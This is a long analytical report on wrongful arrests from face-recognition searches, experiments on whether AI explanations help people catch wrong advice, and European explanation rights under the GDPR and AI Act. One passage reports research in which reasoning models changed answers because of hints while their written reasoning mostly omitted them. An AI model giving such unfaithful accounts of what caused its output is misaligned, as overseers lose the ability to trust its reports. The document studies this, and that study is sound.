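Fargo adopted a permanent policy the day after the press conference. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers should submit every probe image from an incident and must record who ran the search and how many leads it produced. They may no longer use other police departments' systems. Before a case goes to prosecutors, a supervisor must review it for independent evidence. These rules address the mistakes in the Lipps case quite directly, but they do not require officers to record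 a candidate's rank or score, and they do not specify whether a line-up counts as independent evidence.

In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and Heck for $10 million, alleging false arrest, malicious prosecution and poor training. She says she lost her home and car while in jail. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reports that the city denied her allegations and asked the judge to dismiss the case permanently. Prosecutors had dismissed the criminal charges against her only provisionally. Fargo's interim police chief told A&E, in *AI Sent an Innocent Grandma to Jail for 5 Months* (2026), that prosecutors could refile the charges if further investigation supported it.

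### Why Robert Dillon's line-up was not a second opinion

Robert Dillon's case, unlike Lipps's, involved a witness line-up, and it shows why a line-up can make a false match look stronger than it is. The ACLU announced his lawsuit in June 2026 in *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) and amended the complaint in July. The following account comes from that complaint, and no court has yet tested it.

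In November 2023 a man tried to persuade a young girl to leave a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. An officer used his phone to photograph the surveillance footage as it played on a computer screen. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, circulated images of the suspect, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran them through a face search. O'Connell recorded the result in his notes as a "93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Dillon's lawyers believe the sergeant did not say how many other candidates the software had returned or how high they had scored.

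O'Connell then requested a line-up of six photographs, including Dillon's. Another officer showed them to the restaurant manager, who was "100% percent sure" about Dillon. She had been busy during the incident and had not heard everything the man said to the girl, but she recognised him as a regular customer. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. O'Connell's warrant application presented the manager's choice as agreeing with the face search.

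In an ordinary line-up, police suspect one person for a reason other than appearance, such as a fingerprint, and place that person's photo among fillers, who are people known to be innocent. A witness who picks the suspect adds new evidence, because an innocent suspect would be no more likely than the fillers to resemble the culprit. A face search removes this protection. The software chose Dillon from millions of people because he looked like the man in the footage, whereas the police chose the fillers because they looked like Dillon. A witness who accurately remembered the culprit would therefore tend to pick Dillon even though he was innocent.

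An example with invented identification rates shows how much difference lookalikes can make. Suppose 40 of 1,000 face-search leads are right, in line with the Detroit chief's estimate. If witnesses pick the suspect in 60% of the line-ups that contain the real culprit, they make 24 correct identifications. If they pick an innocent suspect 10% of the time, they also make 96 false identifications, and one identification in five is correct. If the innocent suspects are lookalikes and witnesses pick them 40% of the time, there are 384 false identifications, and only 6% of all identifications are correct. The witnesses have then added very little, because 4% of the leads were right before the line-up. The manager's certainty doesn't help much either, because a person can be certain about a very good lookalike.

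O'Connell had evidence that did not depend on Dillon's face. He asked for a search of licence-plate cameras, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. Dillon could have travelled in another car, but the result counted against him being the man O'Connell was looking for, as did the manager's description of a regular customer. Dillon had also told O'Connell by phone that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to Dillon's lawyers, O'Connell left all of this out of the warrant application.

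The judge who signed the warrant therefore approved the arrest based on a high score and an apparently independent witness. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and he spent a night in jail before posting bond. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. O'Connell's investigation had been inactive for more than six months before he applied for the warrant, so a lack of time does not explain the omissions. The judge needed the licence-plate result, the quality of the probe image and the full candidate list more than anyone else did. A warrant form with a space for each would have made them harder to leave out.

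Each agency has since placed responsibility elsewhere. Jacksonville Beach police said the decision to proceed with a warrant belonged solely to the State Attorney's Office. T.K. Waters, the sheriff of Jacksonville, whose office ran the search, said that if an officer brought him only a face-search hit, "I would probably kick you out of my office." The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which operates FACES, said the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to treat a search result as grounds for arrest. This is an example of Bovens's problem of many hands, although O'Connell's alleged omissions make his part easier to identify than most.

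### Detroit's rule after the Robert Williams case

Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 for stealing watches from a shop, and held him for about 30 hours. A face search had wrongly suggested him, and a security contractor who had only watched the surveillance video then picked him from a line-up. Williams sued, and the city settled in June 2024 for $300,000 and new rules. The main rule bars police from arresting someone on a face-search result alone, or on one followed only by a photo line-up. The city also agreed to train its officers and to audit cases since 2017 in which police used a face search to obtain a warrant. Yu and Wessler, two ACLU lawyers, note that Indiana has a similar protection in state law.

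The second part of Detroit's rule is more useful, because many departments already told officers not to rely on a match alone. Jacksonville Beach's policy described results as "strictly investigative leads" and instructed officers to make their own identification, but did not specify how. An officer could easily think a line-up was enough. Detroit's rule would have required more evidence before police could arrest Dillon.

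It might not have prevented every other arrest of this kind. In the case of Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman who spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, officers compared the photographs themselves and thought the two women looked similar. An officer who has just seen a search result can make the same error as a witness in a line-up. A stronger rule would require at least one piece of evidence that does not depend on the suspect's appearance, such as phone location data, fingerprints or bank records. Yu and Wessler write that police in Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

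Under such a rule, some guilty people will stay free longer while police look for more evidence, and some will never be charged because there is none. In both the Lipps and Kimberlee Williams cases, however, police lacked evidence that the suspect, who lived in another state, had been anywhere near the crime. Checking that before an arrest seems a modest burden compared with months in jail.

The evidence that Detroit's rule works is weak. Yu and Wessler list three known wrongful arrests by Detroit police, in July 2019, January 2020 and February 2023, and none since. At that pace, we would expect one or two more in the two years after the settlement, but even if the rule had no effect, there would be about a one-in-five chance of none. The last of these arrests also came 16 months before the settlement. Some cases take years to come to light. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021,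 but her case became public only in April 2026. A comparison of Detroit's face-search cases before and after the rule would be better evidence, including how many led to warrants and how many of those warrants prosecutors later abandoned.

### What the defence may learn under State v. Arteaga

Corroboration rules apply before an arrest, while *State v. Arteaga*, a 2023 New Jersey appeals court decision, concerns what happens afterwards. Detectives investigating an armed robbery sent a surveillance image to the New York Police Department, whose face search returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him from photographs. His lawyers asked for details of the search, but the trial judge denied the request.

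The appeals court reversed that decision. The defence had asked for information about the software and its error rates, the original image and any edits to it, the database, the list of candidates with their scores, and the analyst's qualifications. The court held that this information was relevant to the reliability of the identification and could help Arteaga raise reasonable doubt. It reasoned that the technology was so new that nobody could tell whether the information would help him until his lawyers had seen it.

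This gives the defence a right to an explanation, although much of it concerns provenance, error rates and the decision record rather than the model's reasoning. It could have helped Dillon, because a jury would have had little reason to be impressed by his 93% if ten other men had scored 92%. Lipps's lawyer could have learned that the software had never searched the surveillance photos. The Fargo police chief says he discovered this only in March 2026, nearly three months after Lipps's release.

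The right also has serious limits. It binds trial courts only in New Jersey. In Florida, Willie Lynch could not obtain enough information to challenge the search that led to his arrest in 2015, even though the software gave the match a low level of confidence. The right also helps only people whom prosecutors have already charged, some of whom will be in jail while their lawyers argue over the documents. European explanation rights do not depend on a criminal charge.

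A defendant must also know that a search took place. In Kimberlee Williams's case, a bank investigator emailed the suspect's picture to a national list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a face search. The bank told one county's police that face-recognition software had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that someone had "recognized" her. Yu and Wessler say that police concealed the search from the court when they applied for a warrant. A duty to disclose every search to the judge and the defence would make the right in *Arteaga* much more useful, but only if the police themselves knew where the name had come from.

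### Who has faced consequences

In the cases described here, cities have been more willing to pay the people arrested than to discipline officers. Detroit paid Williams. Jacksonville Beach promoted O'Connell to corporal in December 2024, less than two months after prosecutors dropped the charges against Dillon. In KFGO's *Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation* (2026), Zibolski said there might be no discipline because he had found no malicious or intentional conduct. He retired that month and said his decision was unconnected to the case.

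American law makes it hard to win damages from an individual officer. Qualified immunity protects officials unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. A warrant gives an officer further protection, because a judge has agreed that there were grounds for the arrest. To overcome that protection, a plaintiff generally has to show that the officer knowingly or recklessly misled the judge about something important, or that no competent officer could have thought the evidence sufficient. Dillon's lawyers therefore concentrate on what O'Connell left out of his warrant application.

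These protections may be weakening for arrests based on face searches. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a lawsuit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had arrested for cheque fraud after a face search. The judge ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that qualified immunity did not protect the detective at this stage, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective has not lost the case, and evidence of other investigative work could still change the outcome. An officer who had arranged a line-up could argue that it corroborated the match, but that argument would depend largely on whether courts accept a line-up built around a lookalike as independent evidence.

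Cities cannot claim qualified immunity, but a plaintiff suing one under federal civil rights law has to show that the city's own policy, custom or failure to train its officers caused the violation. Lipps and Dillon both make claims about training. Dillon's lawyers argue that earlier wrongful arrests elsewhere had given his local police notice of the risk, and that a policy calling results "leads" without explaining how to check them was inadequate. The argument about notice grows stronger as more cases become public. Prosecutors generally have absolute immunity for their decisions to bring charges, so a plaintiff would struggle to recover anything from the office that reviewed the Lipps case.

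Neither Lipps nor Dillon has sued a software company. Clearview told A&E that its product "generates leads" and does not identify people or recommend arrests, and it requires police to acknowledge that its results are not definitive. That is a reasonable defence when a detective ignores the warning. It would be less convincing if the company's display made a lead look like an identification, for example by showing one face with a high score and hiding how many others had scored almost as well. A saved copy of the screen would show whether the display had done this.

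## Experiments on whether explanations help people catch wrong AI advice

An explanation on the display might help an operator notice that an output is based on a bad reason. Researchers have tested this by giving people AI advice that is sometimes wrong, showing an explanation to only some of them, and comparing how often each group follows the wrong advice.

### Biased models in the JAMA trial

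In a trial published in JAMA in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute respiratory failure. The participants read about each patient, looked at the chest X-ray and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be the cause. They saw two cases without AI and six with a model's estimates. For three of those six, the estimates came from models the researchers had deliberately trained to be biased.

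About half of the participants also saw a heatmap, which highlights the areas of the X-ray that most influenced the model. Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how the advice changed that:

| Advice shown | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps seem to have recovered about two points of the lost accuracy, but a difference that small could easily be due to chance. The true effect could plausibly range from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. Even that gain would have left clinicians about four points less accurate than without the biased advice.

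The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one of the biased models gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. The heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density. To benefit from the heatmap, a clinician had to notice that it highlighted bone, work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age, and then disregard the model's estimate. A heatmap shows which part of an image the model used, but not what it detected there or how that affected the result.

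A measured error rate would have been easier to use. If the display had shown that the model predicted pneumonia in nearly every patient over 80, including many who did not have it, clinicians would have known when to ignore the model. But someone would first have had to test the model separately on older patients, which is the developer's or the hospital's job.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested explanations about fairness with people making parole decisions from simulated AI recommendations, and found that the explanations led to fairer decisions. This gives some support to explanations that address bias directly, but the researchers had created the bias themselves, so they knew what the explanations needed to cover. A hospital or parole board can't write such an explanation for a bias it hasn't yet discovered.

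### Written rationales at MIT Solve

Heatmaps are hard to interpret, but a written rationale might make mistakes easier to spot. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with MIT Solve, an organisation that funds social projects. The researchers randomly chose 48 of the 531 entries to its 2024 health equity competition, and 228 people decided which should go on to the next round. They had two and a half minutes per entry.

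Each person worked under two of three conditions: without AI, with a bare recommendation from GPT-4, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. Screeners agreed with GPT-4 54% of the time when they could not see its advice, 73% when they saw the bare recommendation and 75% when they also saw the rationale. The rationale therefore made little difference overall, but it mattered a lot for one kind of rejection. The table shows how often screeners rejected an entry that GPT-4 had recommended rejecting:

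| GPT-4's grounds for rejection | No AI | Bare recommendation | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual, such as having no prototype | 59% | 82% | 79% |
| Subjective, such as poor quality | 24% | 44% | 56% |

The rationale was more persuasive where it was harder to check. A screener can look for a prototype in the application, but has no quick way to check a claim that an idea isn't good enough.

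It did not improve the decisions. In a later version of the study, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), both groups with AI made better decisions than the group without it, but adding a rationale to the recommendation did not improve them further. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a newer version in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Screeners who were given a rationale rejected more of the ideas that an expert panel wanted to advance.

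Wright calls the screeners "experienced evaluators", but 113 of the 228 were undergraduates on a business course and only 72 were MIT Solve staff, reviewers or affiliates. The rationale had a similar effect on those 72, however. The measure of quality is also less firm than a medical diagnosis, because a mistaken rejection here means only that the screener disagreed with the panel.

MIT Solve reports in *Generative AI for Philanthropic Workflows* that its AI screening tool halved the time needed to screen more than 2,900 applications in 2025 without lowering the quality of evaluation. MIT Solve also warns that persuasive rationales may lead reviewers to dismiss unconventional ideas.

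### When checking is easier than doing the task

The MIT results fit a more general hypothesis. According to research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations can make people rely too much on AI, but they reduce overreliance when checking the answer is easier than doing the task alone.

If software advises against a drug because last Tuesday's blood test showed poor kidney function, a doctor can look up the test in ten seconds. Reviewing the whole record might take ten minutes, so the explanation makes an error quicker to find. If the software instead flags a mole as suspicious because its border is irregular, the doctor has to examine the border, which is much of the original task. That explanation mostly gives the doctor a reason to agree.

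The best evidence for explanations comes from questions where the reader has everything needed to check the answer. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with a model that was right 60% of the time:

| Support shown | Agreed when AI was right | Answered correctly when AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
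|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Prediction and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation by a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Participants who saw the language model's explanations caught considerably more of the wrong answers, which would not have happened if the explanations had only made people agree more often. They were also the only group to beat the model's own score of 60%. But when the AI was wrong, they still got more than half of the questions wrong, so an organisation could not rely on them to catch most errors.

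An LSAT question contains the facts needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of the explanation against the text. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the explanations may also have taught people how to approach the question. Operators rarely have all the facts they need. For example, a detective with a face-search result can't tell from the two photographs where the suspect was on the day of the crime.

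Effort also matters after someone has found a mistake. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. If accepting an alert takes one click but rejecting it requires filling in a form, people may accept a wrong alert even when an explanation has helped them spot the error.

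### Doctors given a language model's diagnosis

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues report a clear benefit from explanations. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients each from a short description and at least one scan. One group had no AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

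Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the plain diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify GPT-4's errors. Their own figures give only weak support for that:

| Form of advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Share of wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
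|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 30.6% |
| List of five, first choice | 65% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

The last column covers cases where both GPT-4's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Radiologists followed these errors almost equally often with step-by-step reasoning and with a plain diagnosis. Part of the benefit came from better advice, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made it more accurate. The reasoning had no significant effect when the researchers kept only the cases where all three forms of advice were right or all three were wrong, but it kept an advantage in another analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct.

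The step-by-step version was wrong about only four of the 20 patients, so one unusual case could change the result considerably. The radiologists found all three forms about equally helpful. As with the moderators in the BiasX experiment, their opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to whether it improved their decisions.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared doctors with the public. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. In the first part, 623 people without medical training decided whether photographs showed melanoma, a skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 images that each person saw. The table shows how its advice changed their accuracy:

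| Advice shown | When AI was right | When AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The written rationale made people follow the AI more, both when it was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI was usually right, the rationale still improved overall accuracy the most, by 7.7 points compared with 4.8 for the prediction alone. If the AI had been right only half the time and the effects had stayed the same, the rationale would have lowered accuracy by about four points and the prediction alone by three. An explanation can therefore raise average accuracy while making people worse at catching errors.

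In the second part, 153 primary care doctors named a skin disease from a photograph. They improved most with the prediction alone, by 25.8 points, compared with 17.7 with the written rationale, though chance could explain the difference. Wrong advice barely affected their accuracy. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, whereas other people may use the explanation to form an opinion.

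The doctors may have been less resistant to errors than this suggests. Without AI, they named the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would show no change in accuracy. The clinicians in the JAMA trial started at 73% and lost 11 points. *What's the Difference?* (Mentzou, 2026) also cites evidence that a language model's errors can mislead medically trained people who know about AI. But experience probably gives some protection, because medical students relied on the AI more than the doctors did on the same task.

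The written rationales did help the doctors judge how likely they were to be right. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who has a better sense of when to be unsure can ask a colleague or order another test.

### People and AI compared with AI alone

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. Adding explanations made no significant difference.

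The radiology experiment shows the same pattern, since GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists. This complicates the case for human oversight, because people who overrule a fairly accurate system can replace right answers with wrong ones more often than they correct its mistakes.

The organisation may still have reason to keep the person, because the averages count all errors equally, although some do far more damage, and an operator may have information that the model lacks. But an organisation that presents its staff as a safeguard should measure which errors they catch and which they add.

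### Confidence, sources and opposing arguments

A display can show how likely the AI's output is to be right instead of explaining it. In the LSAT experiment, showing probabilities raised people's accuracy on questions the AI got wrong by 7.5 percentage points but lowered their agreement with correct predictions by the same amount. Since the AI was right more often than wrong, overall accuracy fell slightly. The probabilities seem to have made people trust the AI less in general without helping them tell which answers to doubt.

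In the skin study, people were more likely to follow wrong advice when shown similar images than when shown a heatmap, even though source evidence should be more useful because a person can inspect it. The software showed only images with the same diagnosis as its prediction, so if it wrongly predicted melanoma, every example was a melanoma. Showing the most similar images, whatever their diagnosis, would have been a fairer test of the prediction.

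People may also not look closely at the evidence. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that people's attention to an explanation depended on how surprising the AI's suggestion was. The researchers suspect that people often notice a source without considering what it contains. If so, a link to a document could reassure an operator who never opens it. Operators are especially likely to leave a wrong answer unchecked when it matches their first impression.

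A display can also include arguments against the AI's answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of answers judged correct that are wrong. If someone accepts 60 answers and 15 are wrong, false trust is 25%. False trust was very high when explanations gave only arguments for the AI's answer, and lowest when they gave arguments for and against it.

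This does not necessarily conflict with the radiology experiment, where listing alternatives led doctors to follow 80% of the wrong diagnoses. In the example that Spitzer and colleagues published, the text beside each alternative explained why it was less likely than the first choice. A display meant to help a doctor find errors should include the facts that count against the first choice.

### Deciding first, or without a recommendation

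The double reading that reduced blame among mock jurors may also reduce automation bias, because *Trusting the Tool* lists deciding before seeing the AI's advice as one way to reduce over-reliance.

In the skin study, half of the participants decided before seeing the advice. The rest saw it first, then reconsidered with the advice hidden. Final accuracy was about the same in both groups, but seeing the advice first increased the share of people who were right only when the AI was right. That share was 19 points higher among doctors shown written rationales. It was an average of 8.4 points higher among the public, but that increase was not statistically significant.

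Xu and colleagues recommend that people decide before seeing the AI's advice, but Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, and did little afterwards. A doctor who has settled on a wrong answer may ignore good advice. Mentzou also warns that advice agreeing with a person's first diagnosis may entrench it even when both are wrong.

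The extra time would be hard to justify for thousands of routine moderation decisions, but it is a small burden before an arrest or a planned strike. An organisation that records both answers can also count how often the AI led people to change a right decision to a wrong one.

Another approach is for the AI to help people test their own ideas without recommending an answer. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) compared this with ordinary recommendations in an experiment with 290 people. Both groups were equally accurate, but those given recommendations needed less evidence to reach a decision. Experts were as susceptible to this as novices.

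Two people can be equally accurate but make mistakes that differ in important ways. Suppose two officers each review 100 possible targets and make 20 mistakes. The first wrongly approves 5 targets and wrongly rejects 15, and the second does the reverse. Both are 80% accurate, but the second approves three times as many targets that should have been rejected.

Sometimes showing no advice would be better. In the JAMA trial, switching off the biased models would have avoided the whole 11-point loss, whereas adding heatmaps did not. In the skin study, a correct prediction raised the public's accuracy by 8.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.6, which suggests that the advice would help them on average only if it was right more than about 63% of the time.

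It is hard to know which advice to withhold. A rule that hides low-confidence outputs would still show the errors a biased model makes with high confidence, so someone has to measure the model's errors on different groups of patients. The display should also show when no advice is being given, so that the operator doesn't mistake its absence for an all-clear.

### Whether a rationale reports what caused the output

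A written rationale is called faithful if it reports what led the model to its output. Neither the MIT experiment nor the skin study gives much reason to expect faithful rationales. Lane and colleagues describe GPT-4's reasoning as generated text rather than a trace of how it made the decision. GPT-4 wrote the reasoning before the score, so the text could influence the score, but another run on the same application might produce different reasoning and a different result.

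In the skin study, one model made the prediction and another wrote the explanation. The second model received the diagnosis but had no access to how the first had reached it, so its explanation could not reliably report the cause of the prediction. In one case, the first model mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, and the second described features that fitted melanoma, including that one half of the mole did not match the other.

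Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by changing something that affects its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that an expert favoured a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not apply to current ones, but the experiment shows that a model can write detailed reasoning that omits something that changed its answer.

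An unfaithful rationale can still help someone check an answer. If the rationale cites a blood test, the doctor can look up the result even if the test didn't influence the model. After an accident, the rationale is good evidence of what the operator read but much weaker evidence of what caused the output, so an investigator can't assume it explains the system's mistake.

To find the cause, the investigator could rerun the case several times with one fact changed, such as the patient's age, and see whether the output changes. This is possible only if the organisation or developer has kept the original input and the exact version of the model.

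## European explanation rights and who holds them

In the experiments, researchers gave explanations to the person making a decision, but European law mostly gives them to the person affected, who often can't ask for one until the decision has taken effect. The two main laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 25 May 2018, and the AI Act of 2024, which also creates duties towards operators. The Digital Services Act covers reasons for moderation decisions.

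### Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR

Article 15 lets anyone ask an organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. If the organisation got the data from someone else, it must also provide any available information about the source. This right applies whether a person or a machine made the decision. The organisation normally has one month to reply and can take two more months if the request is complex.

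Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply when the person explicitly consents, when a contract requires such a decision, or when the law authorises it. A person who consented or signed a contract can still ask for a human to step in, give their own view and contest the result. Where an organisation makes automated decisions covered by Article 22, Article 15 also entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

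The word "solely" creates a loophole, because an organisation could pay someone to approve every output and then argue that it does not have to explain the logic to anyone. European regulators have tried to close this loophole with guidelines that require meaningful human involvement from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision.

### SCHUFA and scores that others rely on

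A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to explain the score. The agency told her the score and outlined its method in general terms, but said that the weight it gave each factor was a trade secret. It also argued that the bank had made the decision.

On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling puts the duty to explain on the organisation that knows how the score works, in this case the credit agency SCHUFA. Otherwise the customer would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the bank that made the decision didn't know how the score worked and SCHUFA could say that it hadn't decided anything.

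The Court did not say how strong the reliance must be. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A sepsis alert that nurses usually dismiss would probably not qualify. There is a stronger argument that a list officers approve in 20 seconds per name would qualify, although military use falls outside these laws.

### Dun & Bradstreet and the content of an explanation

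The next case began when an Austrian phone company relied on an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a customer a contract costing €10 a month. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer's credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her. One Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give her meaningful information about the logic of the credit check. Another court, which had to enforce that finding, asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what Dun & Bradstreet must do in practice.

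The Court replied on 27 February 2025 that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the Court's requirement that the explanation be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. A complex formula is not enough, because most people couldn't use it. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

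Suppose the pass mark is 60 and the customer scored 54. The company tells her that three years at her current address, instead of one, would have raised her score to 62. If she has lived there for five years, she can see that the company's data are wrong. But several changes might have raised her score above 60, and the company chooses which one to mention. It could tell her about the address and leave out that her neighbourhood had lowered her score by more.

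The words "actually applied" also rule out some explanations that sound convincing. A company would probably not meet the Court's standard if, as in the skin-disease experiment, a second model wrote the explanations without information about how the first had reached the score.

A company can still claim trade secrecy, but it must give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Stibbe's *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"* says this is likely to significantly affect organisations that use AI to make automated decisions about people.

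This process is slow, however. The Austrian court made its reference in February 2022, according to the judgment in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, and waited three years for an answer.

### What the AI Act gives operators

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because their use is listed in Annex III, which includes policing, migration, employment and credit. Others are part of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. Three articles are especially important for operators.

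Article 13 requires the developer to supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its known limitations and, where appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. This gives the operator's organisation an error rate, but the rate comes from the developer's own tests. A system can perform much worse in a particular hospital than in those tests, as the first Epic sepsis model did.

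Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act makes this oversight a condition of selling the system, whereas the US FDA's review criterion exempts some software from device regulation because clinicians can check it.

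Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to follow the instructions, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must also tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps to make decisions about them.

Constantino (2025), in *Accountable AI*, notes that some lawyers think Article 14 binds only developers. He argues that oversight requires the developer to provide a system that people can control and the organisation to actually control it. This makes practical sense, because a stop button is useless if managers punish anyone who presses it. But Constantino accepts that it is too early to know how courts will apply the two articles.

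None of these articles sets a minimum time for checking an output, so an organisation could train its staff well and then give them ten seconds per case. A lawyer could argue that these staff lack the "necessary support", but a court would have to agree. The articles also don't give an individual operator a right to know why the system produced a particular result.

### The affected person's right in Article 86

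Article 86 lets an affected person ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that aren't solely automated, so an organisation can't avoid it just by having an employee approve the output. But the organisation might try to satisfy Article 86 with a vague statement, such as that an official considered the system's recommendation along with other information. The person affected needs to know what that other information was, and whether the official would have decided differently without the recommendation.

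The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, except those used in critical infrastructure. Most diagnostic software is high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list. A patient whose radiologist relied on software that missed a tumour would therefore usually have no right to an explanation under this article. Software that sorts emergency patients by urgency is on the list, so a patient it wrongly ranked as low priority could ask for one. Compensation for either patient is a separate question, governed partly by product liability law.

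### Military and police use

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an EU country's army used a system like Lavender or Maven, the Act would not require anyone to give targeting officers instructions for using it or to give a survivor an explanation. The GDPR also does not cover national security activities.

The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states, and explaining how an army selects targets could help an enemy avoid attack. That risk is a good reason not to give a suspected fighter an explanation before a strike, but a poor one for withholding error rates and the age of the data from the army's own officers. The army could give them this information under its own rules.

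Police work comes under a separate EU directive instead of the GDPR. A suspect can ask for their data and any available information about where it came from, but the directive's right of access does not include the logic of an automated decision. Countries can delay or restrict access to protect an investigation.

Article 26 of the AI Act also bars police from taking a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the result of a face search of recorded images. This might not have prevented an arrest like Angela Lipps's, because the Fargo detective had also compared the pictures himself. Detroit's rule is stricter because it requires more than a search result and a photo line-up.

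### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

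| Provision | Who benefits | What it provides | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | The person the data describe | The data, their source and, for automated decisions, the logic | 25 May 2018 |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The affected person | Protection from solely automated decisions, with exceptions | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The organisation and its operators | Instructions, accuracy and known limitations | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
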